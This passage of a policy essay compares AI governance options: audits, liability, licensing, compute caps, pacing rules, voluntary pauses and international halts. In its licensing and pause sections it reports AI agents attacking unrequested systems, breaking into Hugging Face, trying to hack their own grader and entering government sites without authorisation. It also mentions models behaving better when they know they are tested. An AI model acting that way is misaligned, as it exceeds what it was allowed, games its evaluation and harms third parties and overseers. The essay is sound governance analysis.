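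Reports also have to reach people who can use them. All three states keep individual reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and it keeps details of weaknesses from attackers. But another developer with the same flaw may not learn of it for a year or more unless officials pass on a warning. California and Illinois also protect employees who tell the authorities about catastrophic dangers, which partly makes up for what companies leave out of their reports.

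### Outside audits

Frameworks and incident reports both depend on the company's own account. Illinois is the first state to require an independent check of that account. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as part of a broader shift in regulation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, on its internal controls and on any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

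An audit is more intrusive than a report because outsiders examine the developer's records, but the developer can still build what it wants. Audits don't fit neatly on the Nuffield ladder and fall somewhere between providing information and using disincentives.

The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements for frameworks, so a company that promises little in its framework can pass without being safe. The median score of 18% makes this a practical worry and suggests that audits will be more useful if states first say what a framework has to contain.

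The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has objected that no credible market of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That may be true, though the group has an interest in saying so. But auditors are unlikely to train for work that nobody has to buy, and Illinois left almost 18 months for the market to develop between signing the law and requiring the first audits.

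A more serious problem is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Similarly, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just inside the legal limit when the true figures exceeded it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who got a fixed fee from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories went on to pollute less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so the result may not fully apply to AI. It still suggests that audits can reduce harm, and that Illinois's rule against payment by result deals with only part of the problem.

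A national version is starting sooner, on a voluntary basis. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). They have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If they keep to this timetable, auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires them.

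In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves". By Baldwin's reasoning, this is a fair place to start with companies, provided the state is ready to go further. But if the auditors' findings stay private, outsiders will find the Accord as hard to judge as the English Responsibility Deal.

### Liability and insurance

Under liability rules, a developer can release a model but must pay for the harm it causes. This resembles the sixth rung because it makes a careless choice more expensive without forbidding it. Curl and Rozenshtein treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as a basic question in designing AI policy. Liability does some of both, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

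The EU is about to extend liability for harm caused by AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois add little to developers' liability to injured people. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no new right to sue, though ordinary negligence law still applies.

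Liability works well for accidents that a company could afford to pay for, but badly for catastrophes, and it couldn't be enforced at all after one that killed everyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident, although spending up to $50 billion would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

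Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer with money at stake can demand safeguards in advance, as fire insurers demand sprinklers. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for AI catastrophes. Some American insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance would cover larger losses than a developer could pay for alone, but an insurer can also go bankrupt, so the very largest could still go unpaid. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and then caps their total liability, which leaves the largest losses with the public.

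The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts get round this by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. The idea depends on courts being able to judge how close an accident came to catastrophe. It also depends on the accident coming to light, and the three state laws don't require companies to report most near misses.

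### Does safety research belong at the bottom?

Research on making AI safe restricts no one. If the ladder ranks intrusiveness, funding this research belongs at the very bottom, assuming it has a rung at all. Theis and White found no rung for research funding when they sorted English obesity policies. The nearest rung is probably the third, enabling choice, because a new safety method gives developers an option they did not have before.

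Governments already fund some AI research, though not much of it is clearly about catastrophic risk. SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe, fair and innovative AI, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. New York has launched an AI research centre at SUNY Binghamton with $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). How much either would reduce catastrophic risk depends on what people study there.

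The same option ranks worse by remaining risk, because research helps only if its results arrive before the dangerous model does and developers then use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unrestricted development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that successful research would halve it. If there is a 50% chance that the results arrive in time and a 60% chance that developers then use them, research lowers the expected risk by 0.5 × 0.6 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. The remaining risk is 8.5%, compared with 5% for licensing in the earlier example.

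Recent evidence on timing is not encouraging. The frameworks study found that companies' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that most frameworks described open research directions instead. So companies' published plans for the danger that worries many safety researchers most rely partly on unfinished research. In Gan's model, too, a year of permitted delay is enough only if safety research proves productive.

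There is also some evidence that developers leave good methods unused. Combining the best practices in existing frameworks would triple the median score, and nearly quadruple it in governance. Those practices needed no further research, because a competitor had already published them. Some companies may follow them without saying so, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

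Safety research can also speed up AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people preferred. Researchers who worried about safety helped to develop it as a way of teaching goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, whose success from late 2022 drew enormous investment into the field. Defenders of the work can reply that other developers would soon have found the technique, and that a model is safer if it does what people ask. Both replies seem reasonable to some extent, but nobody knows how much the technique sped up AI.

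In the example, if the research programme sped up the arrival of dangerous models and added one percentage point of backfire risk, the remaining risk would be 9.5%. If it added two points, the remaining risk would be 10.5%, and the programme would be worse than doing nothing, like the cycling lessons in Australia. This risk varies between projects. Better protection against the theft of weights adds almost nothing to what a model can do, while a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell. Funders can reduce the backfire risk by favouring projects that do little to make models more capable or easier to sell.

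Safety research therefore has no fixed place on a ladder that ranks measures by remaining risk. Its position depends on how much time researchers have and whether developers must use their findings, and stricter measures can change both. In the example, a rule that slowed development by a year would raise the 50%, and a rule that required developers to adopt proven methods would raise the 60%. If both figures reached 90%, the same research would cut the risk by about four points instead of 1.5.

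## AI measures that limit what may be built

Measures stricter than audits or liability either require developers to get permission, which can be refused, or set a limit that nobody may pass. Most of them would restrict choice, the seventh rung of the Nuffield ladder. A full halt would eliminate choice for frontier developers, which is the eighth rung. The public would mostly lose products that do not exist yet.

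### Licensing

When a product needs a licence, it stays off the market until officials approve it, even if they do nothing. Under a 1938 American law, by contrast, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. When an application for thalidomide arrived in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly returning the papers as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Elsewhere, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by about half, though other economists doubted that it explained the whole drop.

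A government could require a licence before a company trains an AI model, uses it internally, or sells it. The requirement for a training licence can depend on training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. Licences for internal use or sale can depend on tests of the finished model. A licence that covered only sales would miss much of the danger, since a model can do harm while its maker is still testing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

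Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. None of the American state laws requires such a licence. The nearest current proposal is in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation published on November 30. Under it, government agencies or testers they license would have to examine frontier models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This is a veto rather than a licence, because a company could go ahead until officials acted. Because testing would be compulsory, the difference might be small in practice.

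OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, starts to describe what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce this sort of documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of capability. A licensing office would therefore often have to rule on arguments that neither it nor the developer could fully check.

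Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

A developer could get around licensing by training in a country that doesn't require a licence, by keeping a run just under the threshold, or by tuning a model to pass the known tests. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. How much licensing would reduce the risk depends mostly on how often officials would refuse applications. Licensing would amount to registration with more paperwork if they approved every application, and to a pause if they refused nearly all of them, although each developer could end the pause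 for itself by bringing better evidence.

### Compute caps

In the state laws, passing 10^26 operations only brings extra duties. A compute cap would make some such number a maximum.

Compute is attractive to regulators for practical reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) points out that large data centres are hard to hide, that a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, that anyone can count chips and operations, and that very few firms make the most advanced chips. Ideas and data have none of these properties. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier work, so inspectors would have few places to visit.

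Counting the operations in a training run is simple. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the running time, and the fraction of top speed they achieve in practice. If a company trains on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, for 100 days at 40% of top speed, the total is about 7 × 10^25 operations. Under a cap of 10^26, the company would have to stop after about another 45 days.

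Choosing the compute limit is much harder, because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. A regulator would probably start from the largest model that people have used without disaster and add or subtract a margin. It would also have to decide which computing counts. If only the main training run does, a company can avoid the limit by moving work into preparation beforehand or refinement afterwards. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose counting every computation whose result, if it were different, could change the model's output. Taken literally, that includes the work of any other AI that wrote the training data. This rule closes many loopholes, but an auditor would have trouble tracing all the computation.

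Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on training compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a cap began, a model trained with 10^26 operations would be as good as one that had needed 8 × 10^26 at the start. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap by about 65% every year. Algorithms are probably improving faster now, since Amodei attributes the much faster progress since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI.

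The other weakness of a training cap is computing done after the main training run. Developers can improve a model with long stretches of reinforcement learning. A finished model also often solves harder problems if it works on them for longer or if many copies work together, and a training cap does not limit that computing at all. Developers can also distil a model, which means using relatively little computing to train a small model on a large one's answers. A regulator could also limit how fast models run, but customers would notice that restriction, whereas a training cap mostly affects companies.

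A cap on the size of each model would probably restrict companies a lot at first, but less over a few years. It would also leave them free to run thousands of small experiments, which is how researchers find better algorithms. The more recent proposals therefore limit the total compute a company uses for research.

One advantage of a cap over a licence is that officials don't have to judge how dangerous each model is. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal study, courts and regulators might use training compute as a rough measure of risk even under existing law.

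### Pacing by making models wait

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, which would make a slowdown possible if people later wanted one, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

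Competition is the reason for going to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground, so none of them moves first.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for slower progress. He had dismissed the idea in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because of how quickly AI was now helping to build AI (recursive self-improvement) and because of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers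 used it well.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits with their governments' help. Governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the man whose company is winning. The objection is weaker against the November essay, which proposes binding law.

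That essay also proposes a specific pacing rule. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models, and an agency could extend the wait. The rule limits one particular use of a model. It works because each generation of AI speeds up research on the next, so the delays add up across generations. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

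Inspectors would have to know what a company's own staff and software do with a model, which is much harder to see than a public release. The company could evade the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" better than the last. It could also run forbidden research on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that hiding research this way works against almost any limit on AI research, even one that doesn't mention compute.

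The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several measures would buy. The estimates are medians from its own models.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late while other research continues | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about 1 year |

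The figures refer to slightly different milestones. The first concerns dangerous capabilities, the two for waiting periods are delays to the full automation of AI research, and the last concerns the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration that might follow automation. The waiting periods would delay an AI able to do nearly all office work by longer, about four weeks and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. The 60- to 90-day estimate also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. The project's forecasts are highly uncertain, but its staff want a slowdown, so they have no obvious reason to understate what a waiting period achieves.

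Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that Amodei's offer of 14 days per model generation would total 84 days if six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return. He likens the offer to slowing slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment. The offer has some value as a rehearsal, as Lifland also grants, because nobody has yet tried to enforce such a rule inside a company.

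### Pacing by moving compute

In August the AI Futures Project listed four ways for the American government to control how fast its own companies develop AI: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The project suggested that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research. They would have to publish nearly all the safety work. Auditors would then not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company is unlikely to publish its best capability ideas where rivals can read them. The rule on older models was a much longer version of Amodei's wait, perhaps nine months.

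By November two of the staff, Larsen and Dean (2026), had worked out one approach in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which combines disclosure with a cap. Companies would log every job on their chips, with its owner, the type of chip and the hours used. They would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and convert usage on different chips into a common unit. For the full version of the plan, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the accounts. The cap would then limit the share of compute that goes into capabilities, and companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

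In their example, an unrestrained company puts 66% of its compute into capabilities, counting the customer conversations it trains on. They estimate that holding this share to 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. A rough calculation shows why. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% divides research compute by 4.4. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's model, it regains its old research compute after about 13 months and then follows the same path about a year late. To delay it further, the regulator would have to lower the share again.

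Larsen and Dean think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable. They also think a determined company could get around their basic accounting by renting computers outside its own accounts or labelling a capabilities project as safety work, possibly without anyone lying outright. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows.

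In his November essay, Amodei prefers stopping models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Unlike a flat cap, this would let a careful company go faster than a careless one. Lifland and his colleagues prefer the cap for now because an auditor can count chips more reliably than anyone can grade safety. IFP, a Washington think tank, would combine the two ideas in an "if-then" rule. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks. Incentives would push companies to move resources elsewhere, for example into spreading existing AI through the economy, only once they passed a threshold.

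Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a reason to doubt that capabilities research is the best source of compute for extra safety work. His model has the same trade-offs as before, but compares two sources, customers and capabilities research. Taking the compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. Larsen and Dean's example is nearly the reverse, since customers' share grows from 19% to 51%.

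The two results are less contradictory than they look. In Gan's model, the regulator again limits delay in advance, so the model cannot show the benefit of a long delay. It also assumes that more safety compute reliably increases safety. Someone who doubts that, or wants time for treaties and public debate, can support slowing capabilities for reasons the model leaves out. In either case, a remaining risk of 51% would exceed any ceiling discussed so far.

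Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that pacing is popular partly because nobody has defined it, and that its opponents therefore attack things its supporters don't want. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to adopt a bad version if no good one is ready. The November plans partly address his concerns.

The most common objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones may catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the American lead comes less from being a few months ahead in research than from having about nine times as much AI compute, which pacing leaves in place. As AI takes over more research and other work, more chips mean more AI workers, so the country with more chips could speed up again quickly. This argument depends on export controls continuing to work. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese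 companies learn partly from American models, by distilling or stealing them, so slower American progress would slow Chinese progress too. Neither argument covers a slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks would be needed to make the risk very small.

### OpenAI's two pauses

A company can also stop on its own, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources into safety. OpenAI promised better monitoring and containment at every stage of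 training.

The second pause, barely a month later, was wider. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. The company had disclosed that agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On September 28 it also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

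OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, lists changes at the company. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out of their own containment, so that staff can close them. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from the inside.

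The pauses did almost nothing to delay dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay it by two to three days, which suggests that an 11-day stop at a single company would have very little effect. The pauses were useful because of the repairs. An isolated training system and a working stop button make a repeat of the summer's incidents less likely, and an engineer can check whether both exist. However, the September incident is evidence that the August repairs had not been enough.

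There was never much doubt that OpenAI would comply, because it wrote the condition for restarting and decided when it had met it. A voluntary pause is weak because a company can relax its condition when a competitor pulls ahead, and other companies have no obligation to stop for the same fault. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

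Some people think companies should stop entirely without waiting for rivals, a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it in reply. Häggström, who supports it, holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever competitors do. This principle is hard to reject as stated, but people dispute whether one company's stopping would delay anything, since its rivals might do the work instead.

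### An international pause with conditions

An international agreement could remove that problem by requiring everyone to stop in response to the same event. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional treaty. Countries would agree on a compute threshold, and the treaty would apply only to models above it. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit these models and their developers' security and management, and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

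This proposal resembles international licensing in which compute above a threshold triggers an inspection and the audit's findings can trigger a pause. As algorithms improve, developers can make dangerous models below the threshold. Inspectors may also disagree about what is unacceptable, especially when the model belongs to their own country's leading company. The proposal would impose little burden if the danger never came, which makes it easier to accept in advance than an outright halt.

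The AI Futures Project would reverse the condition. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race. The project's scenario of a negotiated slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. One of its makers told Lawfare that it was deliberately a bit optimistic about what governments would choose.

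Either version needs a way for rivals to check on each other. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, josefely (2026) argues that a country that slows down while its rival secretly doesn't is worse off than if it had never agreed, so a promise without verification is of little use to either side. josefely therefore considers checks that each country could carry out alone as well as those that need the other's cooperation. The two governments are at a much earlier stage. In September the White House agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help to pass on a warning but doesn't let either country check on the other.

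### A global halt

The strictest option stops frontier development everywhere until people know how to continue safely. In July 2025 Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, listed what this would take in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Governments would need to know where advanced chips are, by tracking sales and gathering the chips into registered data centres, and to monitor the factories that make new ones. They would need to see what the chips are computing and be able to shut them down. They would also have to guard the weights of existing models and keep track of research. Much of this doesn't exist yet, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis argue that governments should build the ability to halt before they decide whether to use it.

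Under MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (also known as Plan S), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Further training of an existing model would be banned above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 operations and these limits would be legal but monitored. Any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to be kept in a facility that inspectors can monitor. People could keep using current AI systems.

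The limits on unmonitored chips and on training are consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s at top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an owner just inside the chip limit would need two years of continuous running to reach 10^24 operations, or about four years at a more realistic half speed. The training limit is also far below the compute used to train today's frontier models. But if algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a hundredfold margin would last only about four and a half years. Plan S therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

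The research ban is the most intrusive part because it restricts what individual scientists may investigate and publish, while a training limit binds a few companies. On Byskov's account, that freedom is far more valuable than the freedom to choose between chatbots. The ban is also the hardest part to police, because an idea for a better algorithm can begin on a whiteboard, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informers and intelligence agencies to find it.

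A secret project is the other obvious threat. Performing 10^26 operations in a year at half speed takes about 6,300 H100s, which would draw about nine megawatts with their servers and cooling. That much power would be conspicuous in an office building but not in a factory. A government that had hoarded chips before the treaty could probably hide such a cluster for a time, though it would also have to hide the purchases.

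Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency's member states then drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. Chips leave fewer traces than enriched uranium, but for now far fewer factories can make them.

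If inspectors found a hidden data centre, Plan S would let members take protective measures against the country that broke the rules, which could be very dangerous if that country had nuclear weapons. MIRI argues that governments which believed superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own citizens, would have little reason to build it and strong reason to stop others, so the treaty would be mostly self-enforcing. But many leaders do not hold this belief, and the proposal concedes that the political will does not yet exist. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

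## Whether the AI options fall into one order

A ladder of AI options might run from safety research at the bottom, through published safety plans, audits, licences, compute caps and pauses, to a global halt at the top. A regulator could move up it until the risk was low enough, but only if each option kept the same place whatever other measures were in force, however long it lasted, and whichever of its effects people cared about most.

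### Measures that need other measures

Several AI measures achieve little unless another one is already in place, whereas a cigarette tax works whether or not the state also pays for stop-smoking classes. Officials can't enforce a compute cap or a halt without knowing where the chips are and what they are computing. A licensing office can't tell safe models from dangerous ones without reliable tests.

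*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, puts inspection first. Inspectors would work alongside staff in labs and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand, as inspectors do in banks and nuclear power plants. Governments could then enforce a range of policies to slow AI. The article also predicts that unapproved training runs would be extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but less so for secret ones.

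Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly distinguish a halt from an "Off Switch", their name for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. They want governments to build the switch before any halt. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want the switch, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and international instability.

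An unused off switch for AI is hard to place on the ladder. Nobody loses a choice until it is used, so by the wording of the 2007 ladder it belongs near the bottom, with monitoring. But once it is ready, it gives whoever controls it a great deal of power over the industry, and it makes the top rung, eliminating choice, available at short notice.

Because of this dependence, scoring measures one at a time is misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A register of chips that restricts nobody lowers the risk to 9.5%, a halt without the register lowers it to 8%, and a halt with the register lowers it to 2%. Scored alone, the register reduces the risk by half a percentage point and seems hardly worthwhile, but adding it to a halt reduces the risk by six points.

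The AI options require two separate kinds of preparation, so taking one step on the ladder does not always make the next one easier. Tests prepare a government for licensing, while chip monitoring prepares it for caps and halts. A government with an excellent licensing office could still be unable to enforce a halt. The two kinds of preparation overlap only when companies need a licence to train models, because officials then need monitoring to find those that never applied.

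A rule's strictness can also be a poor guide to how much it achieves. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is enough to deter. It is fairly easy to check whether a chip shipment crossed a border and much harder to check whether a company's internal practices match its promises. They add that certain detection deters people far more than severe punishment, so spending on detection may do more good than raising fines. By that reasoning, a modest limit with good inspectors could reduce risk more than a ban with no inspectors.

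### A short pause and a permanent licence

"Pause" and "licence", like the Nuffield rungs, name types of measure, and each covers measures of very different sizes. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. Barnett and Scher think a global halt might have to last for decades, because researchers may need that long to learn how to continue safely.

Suppose five companies train frontier models. In a one-month halt, they lose five company-months of work. A permanent licensing rule lets them carry on, but applications and waiting take up a tenth of their time, so together they lose half a company-month every month. Their total loss under licensing equals the loss from the halt after ten months and reaches 60 company-months after ten years.

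This arithmetic assumes that stopping completely for one month is as bad as working 10% more slowly for ten months. Many companies would find the full stop worse, since they have wages to pay and customers to keep. And a one-month pause is mild only if people believe it will end on time. But the order of the two measures clearly depends on their length, so a list that places every pause above every licence gets some cases wrong.

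The number of people affected matters too. Curl and Rozenshtein mention "know-your-customer" checks, which companies offering AI services can use to screen out dangerous users. These checks are a small nuisance to every customer, while a ban on the largest training runs heavily restricts a handful of companies. If companies have a weaker claim than individuals to be left alone, as Baldwin argued, the ban may be the milder measure.

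So "a pause" can't be ranked, but "a 60-day stop to training runs above 10^26 operations by American companies" can, at least roughly.

### When one option beats another outright

Even well-specified options may have no single order, because people care about more than one effect. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on restriction, remaining risk and benefits, and better on at least one of them. The table, whose figures are all invented, adds a poorly monitored halt to the earlier example of three options. This halt is slightly less intrusive than the well-monitored one because fewer inspectors visit.

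| Option | Intrusiveness | Probability of catastrophe | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Licensing | 4 | 5% | 90 |
| Poorly monitored halt | 8 | 8% | 30 |
| Well-monitored halt | 9 | 2% | 30 |

Licensing dominates the poorly monitored halt because it restricts less, leaves less risk and delivers more benefit. Neither selection rule would choose this halt, just as neither would choose the one that backfired in the earlier example, so a regulator can reject it before setting a risk limit or a benefit floor.

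Four options make six pairs, and this is the only one in which one option dominates the other. Licensing is safer than unrestricted development but more restrictive and slightly less beneficial. The well-monitored halt is safer than licensing but more restrictive and less beneficial. The options therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs have a clear winner and others can't be compared without a further judgement. A ladder needs a total order, in which every pair can be compared.

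One option rarely dominates another, because restricting developers usually means losing some benefits. A stricter option therefore tends to be worse on two of the three counts and can be justified only if it is safer. It is dominated, and can be dropped from the list, only when it leaves at least as much risk as a milder one because enforcement is weak or the measure backfires. Evidence about enforcement is therefore the most useful kind for shortening the list.

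Uncertainty about the figures makes dominance harder to establish, though not always as much as it seems. Suppose licensing leaves a risk of 2% if AI turns out to be easy to control and 8% if it turns out to be hard, while the poorly monitored halt leaves 4% and 11%. Licensing is safer in both cases, even though the two ranges overlap. Options should therefore be compared under the same assumptions about the world before they are judged impossible to rank.

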